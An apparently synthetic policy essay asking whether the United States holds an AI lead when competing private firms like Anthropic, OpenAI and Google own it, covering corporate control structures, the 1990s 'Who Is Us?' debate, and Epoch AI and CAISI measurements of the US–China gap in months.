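# Whether a national AI lead exists when competing private firms hold it

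## What an AI lead is, who holds it and how to test whether a state has it

An AI lead is the distance between whoever builds the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems and whoever comes next. Politicians and journalists usually attach it to a country. In *As the world debates the risks of AI*, an Associated Press report from Hong Kong, Chan and Castillo (2026) wrote that China seemed to be erasing the US lead, and quoted the researcher Samm Sacks, who called the gap between US and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, built all the American models in that comparison, and they compete with one another for customers, staff and chips. Whether the United States itself has an AI lead, or is only home to companies that have one, depends on what the government can do with the companies' work.

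### What the companies make and sell

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. These models take in and produce text, images or code, and the strongest also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers mostly sell access over the internet. Customers use an app or their own software to send requests to a model running in a data center, and pay a subscription or a fee that rises with use. Developers sell much of this access through cloud providers, which rent out computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through these providers' online marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). A developer can cut off a customer, or a whole country, and those cut off keep only the answers they have already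 received.

The customer never gets the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train better models or train them more cheaply. Some of that knowledge is in code and some is in employees' heads, so an engineer who changes jobs can take it with them. A rival who learns the secrets can build the next model, whereas a thief who copies the weights has only one model, which will soon be out of date.

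Computing power means specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity to run them. Developers need it both to train models and to serve customers. It was Anthropic's largest operating expense in the second quarter of 2026, at $5.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

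Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, noted that the leading American companies mostly keep their models closed, while China is a major force in open-weight AI. Developers can still copy part of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. An ordinary customer account may be enough to do this. Leakage is a broader term for any transfer of capability to a rival country that shortens the lead, whether lawful or not, including through stolen weights, distillation, published methods and the hiring of engineers.

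### The companies at the front

Gul describes the frontier in late 2026 as largely a contest among three companies, Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. Capability is far more dispersed in China, where dozens of developers have their own competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, has the simplest position of the three. It is a division of Google, which is owned by the listed company Alphabet, and it can train its models on Google's own chips (TPUs) in Google's data centers.

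OpenAI began as a nonprofit and now has a commercial arm with outside shareholders. When it reorganized in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of that arm, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company rents its computing power from several suppliers. *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, by 鲍 and 张 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, lists data-center contracts with Oracle for 6 gigawatts (the industry measures capacity by the electricity it draws), an eight-year agreement with Amazon worth $138 billion and a promise to spend a further $250 billion with Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) cites Microsoft's quarterly filing, which shows that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 30, 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's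 total.

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Just before the sale, it projected that two of its suppliers, Amazon and Google, would own 14.7% and 13.7% of the company afterwards, EconoTimes reported. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) put Anthropic's minimum commitments to three cloud providers at $276.2 billion, which it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. About $121 billion of that is due to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic has also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029 from SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, according to Forlini.

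Google owns part of Anthropic, one of its two main rivals, and rents chips to it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, Forlini reported, that suppliers that also compete with it might put their own computing needs first and might learn enough about its business to plan against it. The companies are rivals but not fully independent of one another, so a government that wants to influence Anthropic can also try to do so through Amazon or Google.

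### A lead in months and a lead in capability

A lead is most usefully measured in time, as the number of months a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. The national lead is the gap between the best developer in one country and the best developer in another. The number of strong firms ranked below the best one does not affect that gap.

Press reports often give a lead in capability instead, meaning the difference in test performance on a single date. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that Chinese models were 6% behind in June 2026, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% by October.

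Converting such a percentage into months requires knowing the pace of progress. Let A(t) be the leader's score at time t and F(t) the follower's. The lead in capability today is A(t) − F(t). The lead in time is the number of months L for which F(t + L) = A(t). If the follower gains r points a month, L is the gap in points divided by r. A six-point gap is therefore a six-month lead if the follower gains one point a month, but a two-month lead if it gains three. The gap in points can shrink while the gap in months grows if the test has a maximum score and the leader is already close to it. The leader then has little room to pull further ahead, and the follower may gain the last few points most slowly.

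L is also awkward to measure because it lies in the future. Analysts therefore tend to ask how long ago the leader first reached the follower's present level. That figure equals L only if the follower takes as long as the leader did to get from there to the leader's present level.

Measures of a lead also depend on which models the analyst counts. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in 2026 and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. A comparison of public models omits such a model, although it may be the one a government most wants.

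### Ownership and control

Ownership is a claim on a company's profits and value. Control is the power to decide what the company builds, when it releases a model and whom it serves. Control is roughly proportional to ownership in most companies, but not in two of the three leading AI developers.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes several classes of stock. Strategic partners mainly hold shares that earn the same as others but carry no general vote, so the combined 28.4% or so that Amazon and Google were to own gives them almost no say in shareholder votes. A company belonging to the founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits. But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority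 of the board. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will still largely run the company, since together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

OpenAI also separates control from ownership, but by a different route. In October 2025, Microsoft held slightly more of the commercial arm than the Foundation did, but according to OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time. The Foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), but its control comes from its special rights over the board and doesn't depend on the stake's value.

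A government that bought a quarter of either company would thus have very little control over it. But a government can change what a developer does without owning any of it, if it has a lever. A lever is any legal, financial or contractual means of influencing the company, such as an export rule or a condition in a defense contract. Some writers use "soft nationalization" to mean a gradual build-up of such levers over companies that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review essay argues that the United States has already begun this process, and that the word "nationalization" distracts from the important questions of who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access and who makes the final decision. The essay also counts cloud providers among those with influence, because Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials in 2026 to a way around the safeguards of Fable 5,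 a public Anthropic model, before the government had access to the model restricted.

That is a better starting point than the share register, but it leaves "control" covering several different powers, and a state may have only some of them.

### Five tests

Whether a state "has" the lead is a vague question, so we ask about each power separately. Five tests cover what a government could want to do with a lead. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

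| Test | What the state must be able to do | Example of a pass | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Use the best systems for its own purposes | An intelligence agency runs the newest model on its secure network | The leading developer turns down an army contract, and the army makes do with an older model |
| Exclusion | Keep the best systems from others | Every developer closes its accounts in a rival country on government orders | One developer complies, and its foreign customers move to a competitor |
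| Direction | Steer what developers build, and when | All developers wait three months for safety tests at the government's request | Each developer carries on because it expects the others to |
| Transfer | Deliver the systems to a partner | An ally gets working access on the date in the treaty | The government signs the treaty, and the developer declines to serve the ally |
| Retention | Stop the systems from leaking | A foreign spy agency tries to copy the weights and fails | An engineer takes unpublished training methods to a foreign rival |

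A state can pass a test with one company and fail it with another, or get a mixed result from a single company. By early 2026 Anthropic had put Claude into classified government networks, but it refused to let the model be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which led to an open conflict with the Pentagon. Some months later, according to press reports noted in The Cairo Review, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The United States therefore passes the use test for the NSA's purpose but fails it for some of the Pentagon's.

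The number of companies affects the tests differently. For use and transfer, the state needs one willing developer, and the result depends on how good that developer's model is. Exclusion and retention are harder with three companies than with one, because the state fails these tests if any one firm is careless or unwilling.

### An invented example with three firms

Suppose that a country has three frontier developers. In this invented example, firm A leads, firms B and C are 2 and 3 months behind A, and the best foreign firm, F, is 7 months behind A. All four firms move along the same path at the same speed, so months can be subtracted, and nothing leaks. A leak from any of the three domestic firms could reduce every figure below.

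The national lead is 7 months. If A refuses to serve the state, the best model the state can get is B's, which F will match in 7 − 2 = 5 months. The state can then use a lead of only 5 months, although the national lead is still 7. If B refuses too, the state must turn to C, and its usable lead falls to 7 − 3 = 4 months. In general, the state's usable lead is the number of months F is behind the front minus the number of months the best cooperating firm is behind it.

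If A also refuses to take part in a sharing agreement, the state can promise a foreign partner at most the same 5 months. A partner at F's level would still gain a good deal from B's model, but it would know that a better one existed and that the state could not deliver it.

C could undermine an attempt to exclude F's country. If A and B stop serving customers there and C continues, F itself remains 7 months behind, but anyone in the country who rents C's model is working only 3 months behind the front.

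If a state gets its firms to pause, the national lead shrinks by an amount that depends on which firms comply. Suppose the state persuades only A to pause for 3 months. B passes A after 2 months, and at the end of the pause B is 1 month beyond the point where A stopped, while F is 4 months short of it. The national lead has fallen from 7 months to 5, and B, which never agreed to pause, is now in front. If all three pause for the same 3 months, the lead falls to 4 months, but none of them moves past the point where A stopped.

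## Arguments about whether companies' strength is national strength

Officials and executives describe private American companies' lead in AI as the country's own. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Two months later OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan and warned that "our lead", meaning America's, was narrowing. According to an essay in The Cairo Review, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested in 2026 that the United States could use its AI lead to build a system of global governance that might include China. The same essay reports that Anthropic argues the United States and its leading developers should keep a decisive advantage over China.

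Outside experts use the phrase in the same way. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (June 2026) argues that the US lead gives the government, infrastructure operators and allies time to strengthen their cyber defenses. The commission that produced the report included staff of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang writes that the United States has an "undisputed lead" because its developers, including Google DeepMind, are six to nine months ahead of China's.

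Companies and politicians both gain from describing a company's lead as the nation's, so the fact that they do is weak evidence about who holds the lead. AI developers want the government's help with chips, electricity, building permits and foreign markets, and they have a stronger claim to it if their lead is also a national one. Politicians can take credit for privately funded models. The Atlantic Council's commission described the difficulty better when it called America's main strategic assets in AI "diffuse and largely autonomous".

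### The debate over American companies in the 1990s

Economists and policy writers had a similar argument in the early 1990s, when Americans worried about Japanese makers of cars, chips and electronics. Robert Reich, later Bill Clinton's labor secretary, began it with "Who Is Us?", a 1990 article in the Harvard Business Review. As he recalled in 2005, he argued there that large American corporations were losing their national identity.

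Reich compared two hypothetical companies. Corporation A has its headquarters and owners in the United States but does most of its research, manufacturing and hiring abroad. Corporation B is foreign-owned but does most of that work in America. Reich thought B mattered more to America's future. He assumed that economic policy should raise the value of what Americans can produce, that companies put their best work wherever it is profitable, and that money crosses borders easily while people mostly stay where they are. He concluded that a government should invest in its workers and treat all companies alike, whoever owns them.

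Laura Tyson, who became Clinton's chief economic adviser, accepted Reich's aim but disputed his facts. In "They Are Not Us" (1991), in The American Prospect, she showed that American multinationals had 78% of their assets, 70% of their sales and 74% of their employees at home in 1988. All three shares were higher than in 1977. American companies' research was even more concentrated at home, with only 8.6% done abroad in 1988, down from 9.4% in 1980. Companies like Reich's Corporation A hardly existed, although Tyson allowed that he might be right about the next century.

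Reich replied in The American Prospect (1991) that her figures were tautological, because a multinational counts as American precisely when most of its assets, sales and staff are in America. He also thought the trend was misleading, because many previously domestic companies had just made their first cautious moves abroad, so they now counted as multinationals and raised the average home share. The second objection is a good one, but the charge of tautology is too strong, since Reich himself describes Corporation A as an American company that does most of its work elsewhere. Tyson (2005) reported that the home shares in 2001 were still 77% of production, 79% of capital spending and 74% of employment, so any shift away from America was very slow.

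Tyson and Reich were closer on defense. Tyson held that foreign companies could never fully replace American ones there, but that control of production sometimes matters more than ownership, and that dependence on a few suppliers may be the greater danger. She wanted stricter antitrust supervision of defense suppliers, including American ones. Reich agreed, and asked why American firms should face looser requirements than foreign ones in any respect. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 supports their view, since the supplier that refused some military uses was American.

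Krugman (1994), in *Competitiveness*, denied that countries compete economically in the way companies do. A company that cannot pay its bills closes, but a country does not. Pepsi's success mostly comes at Coca-Cola's expense, but a richer Europe buys more American goods and sells Americans better ones. Krugman reasoned that if foreign competition were holding down American living standards, Americans' purchasing power should have grown much more slowly than their output. From 1959 to 1973, US output per hour grew by 1.85% a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87%. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73% and 0.65%. Slower productivity growth at home explained 91% of the slowdown in purchasing power.

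Policymakers kept using the word "competitiveness" despite Krugman's criticism. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness*, a later reply, argues that they had never understood the term quite as he assumed. Krugman had also accepted that countries compete for status and power. That exception matters more here because much of the talk about an American AI lead concerns cyberattacks, intelligence and war, and his figures on living standards cannot settle arguments about those.

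### When the product can be copied

These writers had cars and memory chips in mind. Unlike a factory, the same model weights can be in several countries at once, and a thief can copy them without removing the original.

Reich's contrast between mobile money and immobile people applies least well to AI, because top researchers move between countries for work while data centers stay where they are built. His advice to ask where the valuable work happens, rather than what nationality the owner is, is still sound but harder to apply. Engineers may develop a model in California, run it in Texas and sell its answers to a bank in Frankfurt, and all three places benefit.

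Tyson's premise about location holds up better. American developers have much of their computing power in the United States, and Wang estimates that total US capacity is roughly seven times China's. But location gives the country less with AI models than it did with chip factories. The government had legal authority over a chip factory on American soil, and no rival could have the same plant. It still has legal authority over AI models held there, but they remain exclusive only until someone copies the weights or learns the algorithmic secrets.

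Copying strengthens Krugman's argument about living standards. If a Chinese company copies an American model, an American hospital that uses the original can still treat as many patients as before. The developer may lose sales and have less to spend on its next model, but that loss is limited. A military advantage, however, depends on the other side not having the same capability, so one successful copy can remove it even if the original still works as well.

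### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that countries become powerful by inventing technologies first. Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarizes the thesis of his book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as the claim that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on how widely a country spreads new technologies through its economy. The book draws on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan.

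Ding's argument concerns technologies that are useful in almost every industry, such as electricity or computing. They raise productivity only after many industries have reorganized their work around them, which can take decades. That requires many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local needs, and the schools and professional bodies that train them. Ding calls this skill infrastructure. A country that has it grows faster for longer, and its economic weight eventually gives it military and political power. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools more widely and became the larger industrial power.

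Ding judged that the United States was better placed than China to build the skills AI requires. The title of an August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, takes the opposite view of American adoption. Chow (2026), in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'*, reports a Hong Kong academic's view that China's strengths in energy and industrial applications could erode the American advantage. The Atlantic Council's commission ranks adoption equal to innovation, and cites a survey in which 38% of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with 79% to 84% of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. Enthusiasm probably affects how soon people try a technology, but it is only a rough guide to how well they will use it.

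If Ding is right, a lead of six to nine months adds little to national power by itself. The government could benefit without controlling any developer, because commercial sales already put the models into American factories and offices. But those sales also spread the technology abroad, and a country that copies a model can use it without having invented it.

His evidence concerns economic growth over decades, so it is less relevant to uses where a few months matter. For example, whoever first has a model that finds flaws in widely used software can repair or exploit them before others catch up. For such uses, the lead itself is valuable, and it matters whether the state can obtain the model in time.

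### Within reach, out of reach or available at a price

Those who call the lead national can point to American law. The companies have their headquarters and many of their data centers and staff in the United States, so Washington can give them orders that Beijing cannot. The Atlantic Council's commission found that allies fear the United States could use a "kill switch" to shut down their AI systems and force a diplomatic agreement, and that this fear pushes them toward building their own. The Cairo Review essay warns that China may come to see American developers as part of a national-security project, regardless of how the companies see themselves.

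A government's legal authority over AI companies does little to show that their strength is national strength, because it also has legal authority over every patent, bank deposit and surgeon in the country. That authority is also more useful for stopping something than for obtaining it. Officials can order a data center to shut down, but they cannot order its engineers to make a better model, and engineers who dislike working under government direction can resign.

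A skeptic might say that the American lead consists of private assets, which no public body can use without the owners' consent. A president who promises an ally the best model, for example, needs the agreement of the company that owns it, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that even a company already working for the government may refuse.

The skeptic is right that private firms own the lead, but private assets can still add to national strength. National income is largely the sum of private incomes, and governments count it as strength because they can tax it and borrow against it. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos shows that a state can use a private model without owning it. The public can benefit even when the state does nothing, for instance if American hospitals repair their software before attackers have an equally good model. But that benefit depends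 on who gets the model first. Anthropic chose who received early access to Mythos, so the defenders it picked were the first to benefit from the extra time the lead provided.

This mixed record best fits the view that the state holds something like an option, which in finance is a right to buy something later at an agreed price. The state can turn private capability into public capability, but it must pay for this and wait. If L is the national lead in months, and d is the number of months the state needs to get today's best model working for its own purposes, the state can use that model for L − d months before the best foreign developer matches it. In the invented country of the previous section, L was 7, so a state that needs 3 months has 4 left. If a court case holds the state up for 8 months, the foreign developer matches the model before the state can use it.

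The state's intervention may also slow the developer down. If the developer works at a fraction s of its former speed for T months while foreign developers maintain theirs, it loses (1 − s)T months of its lead. For example, four months at half speed would shorten its lead by two months.

A full government takeover would probably cause legal delays and slow the developer's progress. It would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law, which would be difficult to resolve quickly, according to an essay in The Cairo Review. If the current model's lead is six to nine months, the delay alone could use it up. The essay also argues that a nationalized Chinese developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. No government has yet nationalized a frontier developer, so this argument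 rests on reasoning about incentives, but it applies at least as well to American researchers, who have other employers to choose from.

Access to a model is much easier for the state to get than ownership. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day process through which developers can let the government examine new models before release. For that limited purpose there may be no delay, since officials see the model before the public does. But a developer that agrees to testing may still refuse to let the government run its model in a military operation. The state thus has many options of varying difficulty, and it cannot know how difficult most of them are until it tries to use its power.

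An option can matter even if the state never uses it. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government expects early access to their strongest models, whether or not any law requires it. Using the option also has drawbacks outside the company. According to the Cairo Review article, each time Washington gains more say over American models, open models, especially Chinese ones, become more attractive to customers who fear US interference.

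### Google DeepMind, foreign investors and foreign staff

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis still runs it from London, but Wang counts it among America's developers. For Britain, DeepMind resembles Reich's Corporation B, a foreign-owned company that does advanced work in the country, so by Reich's test much of its research is a British strength. Tyson's argument that ownership matters supports counting it as an American strength, though DeepMind is a clear exception to the evidence she cited that companies mostly do their inventing in their home countries.

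Legal authority over DeepMind is also divided. The British government can regulate its London offices and staff, while the American government can put pressure on its parent company, Alphabet, and has authority over Alphabet's American data centers. The United States is therefore probably better placed to obtain DeepMind's current model, because Alphabet can have the weights delivered wherever it likes. The next model depends more on researchers, many of whom live in Britain. As long as OpenAI or Anthropic has the best model, counting DeepMind as British would leave the American lead over China unchanged. It would move Britain close to the front, but the British government could do little with that position unless Alphabet agreed.

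Foreign investors are an easier case because their stakes need not bring control. SoftBank, a Japanese company, owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025, and state investment funds from Singapore and Qatar have put money into Anthropic. Reich noted in his 1991 rejoinder that several US agencies treated any foreign stake above 10% as control. That threshold would wrongly class OpenAI as Japanese-controlled, even though the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, so a large foreign stake would not bring control. These investors have a claim on future profits, and their money helps pay for research and computing power subject to American law. If a foreign buyer sought control, the president could block the purchase on national-security grounds under the Exon-Florio amendment, which Tyson cited as proof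 that the law already distinguishes between "them and us".

Staff are harder to classify, because they contribute to the lead but can leave and take what they know with them. Many researchers from China work for American developers, Wang writes, drawn by higher pay, more computing power and talented colleagues. While they stay, they add to American capability by any of the tests above, but the United States cannot call on them once they have gone home. Reich accepted in 1991 that the government might require some critical research to take place in American laboratories employing American citizens, and Tyson listed the same rule among possible remedies for dependence on foreign suppliers. In frontier AI, such a rule would protect some secrets, but American developers would lose some of the people who produce them. The US government imposed a narrower restriction in 2026, when it barred foreign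 staff from two models.

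## Measurements of the gap between companies and between countries

In the summer of 2026 the best Chinese model was roughly four to six months behind the best American one. By November the gap had probably grown to between six and nine months. Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a month apart in August, although that gap changes a lot from one release to the next. Writers in early 2026 often put the American lead at about seven months, an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

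### How Epoch AI scores a model

Testers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. One benchmark is not enough to compare models over several years, because strong models all get nearly full marks on an easy test and weak ones all fail a hard one. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that have taken more than one. The mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different exams.

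Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates C, D and a from all the results it has collected, and a model's C is its ECI. Two models fix the units: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

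The record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before then, according to Epoch AI. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### From points to months

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It scored 157.3 points, against 162.5 for the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5. At 14 points a year, Moonshot would need 4.4 months to make up the difference.

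Analysts can also count back to the date when an American model was as good as Kimi K3 is now. No American model scored exactly 157.3, because developers improve their public models in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, lists three ways to estimate the date. The first uses the next American model above the follower, which understates the lag. For Kimi K3, that model is GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 5, which gives 4.4 months. The second uses the next American model below, which overstates the lag. That model is GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 5, which gives 5.3 months. The third uses a line fitted through all the record-holders. Epoch's fitted line passed 157.3 points around February 10, which gives 5.1 months. scaling01 prefers the fitted line, which has the advantage of not depending on when one company released one model.

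The margin of error matters more than the choice between these methods. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months on the fitted line. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that gives these intervals a sounder statistical basis, but they are still wide.

In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged Kimi K3 to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He thought Moonshot was closer in the later stages of training, which teach a model to use what it knows, and further behind in the first and largest stage. He also observed that each month of lead now contains more progress than it used to.

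The autumn releases support him. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 points by November 11. American developers had therefore gained more than 11 points in five months, about twice the earlier pace. Fable 5.2 is nearly 17 points above Kimi K3. American models were at Kimi K3's level about eight to nine months before mid-November, depending on the method, so the 14-month lead implied by the old pace is surely too long. The true lag may be shorter still, because Chinese developers have released newer models since Kimi K3, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and any that scored higher would reduce it. Late in the month, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months. Wang's estimate for the Hoover Institution, also from November, was six to nine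 months.

### The US government's own measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, uses a similar statistical method but runs its own tests. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it about 91% of the time. CAISI then looks for the earlier American model with a similar score and compares the two models' release dates.

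In spring 2026 CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, so the lag was about six months. For cyberattack skills, the closest match was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was a little over four months.

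Epoch's scores show similar gaps. The first American model to beat DeepSeek V4 Pro's score came out eight and a half months before it, and the first to beat GLM-5.2's came out about seven months before. This close agreement between separate testers is the best reason to trust these numbers to within a month or two. But neither model was China's best on Epoch's scale when it came out. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May, scored higher than GLM-5.2 and lagged by only about five months. CAISI's figures for single models may therefore overstate the national gap slightly.

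### Why percentages mislead

The gap looks much smaller in press reports that give it as a percentage than in estimates that give it in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April, from Stanford's AI Index, that the best Chinese models were 2.7% behind, while CAISI estimated that same spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by eight months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell sharply to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

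Percentage differences between scores on Epoch's ECI scale are meaningless because the scale has no natural zero. Kimi K3 scored 3% below Fable 5. LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in early 2023, scores 96 points, which is only 41% below Fable 5, although the two models' capabilities are hardly comparable.

Rankings can also mislead, because a model can be first in one kind of coding and still be several months behind overall. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the day after Kimi K3's release, pointed out that the model had beaten both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the visible part of websites. The result came from Arena, a company that evaluates AI models.

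### The order of the American developers

The same scale can measure the gap between companies. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for each developer's best public model as of mid-August 2026 and converts points into months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best public model | ECI | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
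| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google DeepMind (US) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI (US) | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

Google DeepMind, usually named as one of the three American leaders, was level with the best Chinese developer. This was partly because Google had not released a new model in its Pro series since February, and its Flash models are smaller.

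In the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place on Epoch's index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Anthropic then regained first place with Fable 5.2.

First place on Epoch's index changed hands at least three times in 2026. Anthropic took it in June from OpenAI, which had held it for six months, since December 2025. OpenAI regained it with GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic then took it back with Fable 5.2. Positions on individual leaderboards may change faster than on Epoch's broader index. A former employee of a frontier developer, jhallard, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that leaderboard positions swap within weeks, if not days.

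The ranking of Chinese companies was less stable. In the first seven months of 2026, the best Chinese model came in turn from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Moonshot. Gul calls this a "rotating cast", and it means a setback at any one Chinese company would barely affect the national gap.

### What is left if the leader drops out

The two gaps together show how much of the lead a state keeps if the leading American developer refuses to work with it and it has to use the second-best developer's model. That share is

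1 − (gap between the first and second American developers) / (gap between the US and China)

The next table applies this to three dates, using Epoch's scores. The November row is only approximate. It uses the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, which newer models may have overtaken by then, and Epoch has revised its scale slightly since August.

| Date in 2026 | Leader | Gap to second US developer | Gap to best Chinese developer | Share of lead kept without the leader |
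|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | OpenAI | 5.8 points | 10.7 points | 46% |
| Mid-August | Anthropic | 0.8 points | 5.2 points | 85% |
| Mid-November | Anthropic | 8 points | 17 points | 52% |

In August, the government would still have had a lead of almost four months over China if it had lost Anthropic. If it had lost OpenAI as well, it would have had no lead, because Google's best public model was level with Kimi K3. In April, losing OpenAI alone would have cut the lead by more than half.

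So rivalry between companies doesn't always give the state a good substitute. The substitute is worst just after one company makes a large jump, which is also when the state has most reason to want that company's model. A government that based its plans on August's figures could have lacked a good substitute in November.

Measuring the gap in months instead of points can change which company matters. OpenAI was the first to pass Kimi K3's level, in March, so removing Anthropic from the record leaves China's lag in July at 4.4 months. Removing OpenAI instead reduces the lag to less than two months, because the first remaining model to pass that level is Anthropic's Opus 4.8, from late May. The lag in months depends on which company reached the follower's level first, while the gap in points depends on which company has the best model today, so a state that wants the best available model should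 look at the points.

### Unreleased models

Epoch's index dates a model from its public release, but developers have their models earlier. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in late June for trusted partners only, according to Latent.Space's *[AINews] OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna* (2026), and released it publicly about two weeks later. Anthropic held Mythos back for longer. Mythos Preview scored 80% when CAISI tested it on PortBench, a private benchmark in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 61%.

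Counting such models would enlarge the American lead, unless Chinese developers hold back models of similar quality. It would also change the table above. Anthropic may have been in a stronger position in April than its public models indicated, in which case losing OpenAI could have reduced the American lead by less than 54%.

### Saturated and public tests

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how saturation hides a gap. On one set of advanced high school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, Mythos Preview 99.5% and GPT-5.5 100%. On PortBench, a harder test, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. Averaging the two tests would make the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 look about half as large as it is on PortBench.

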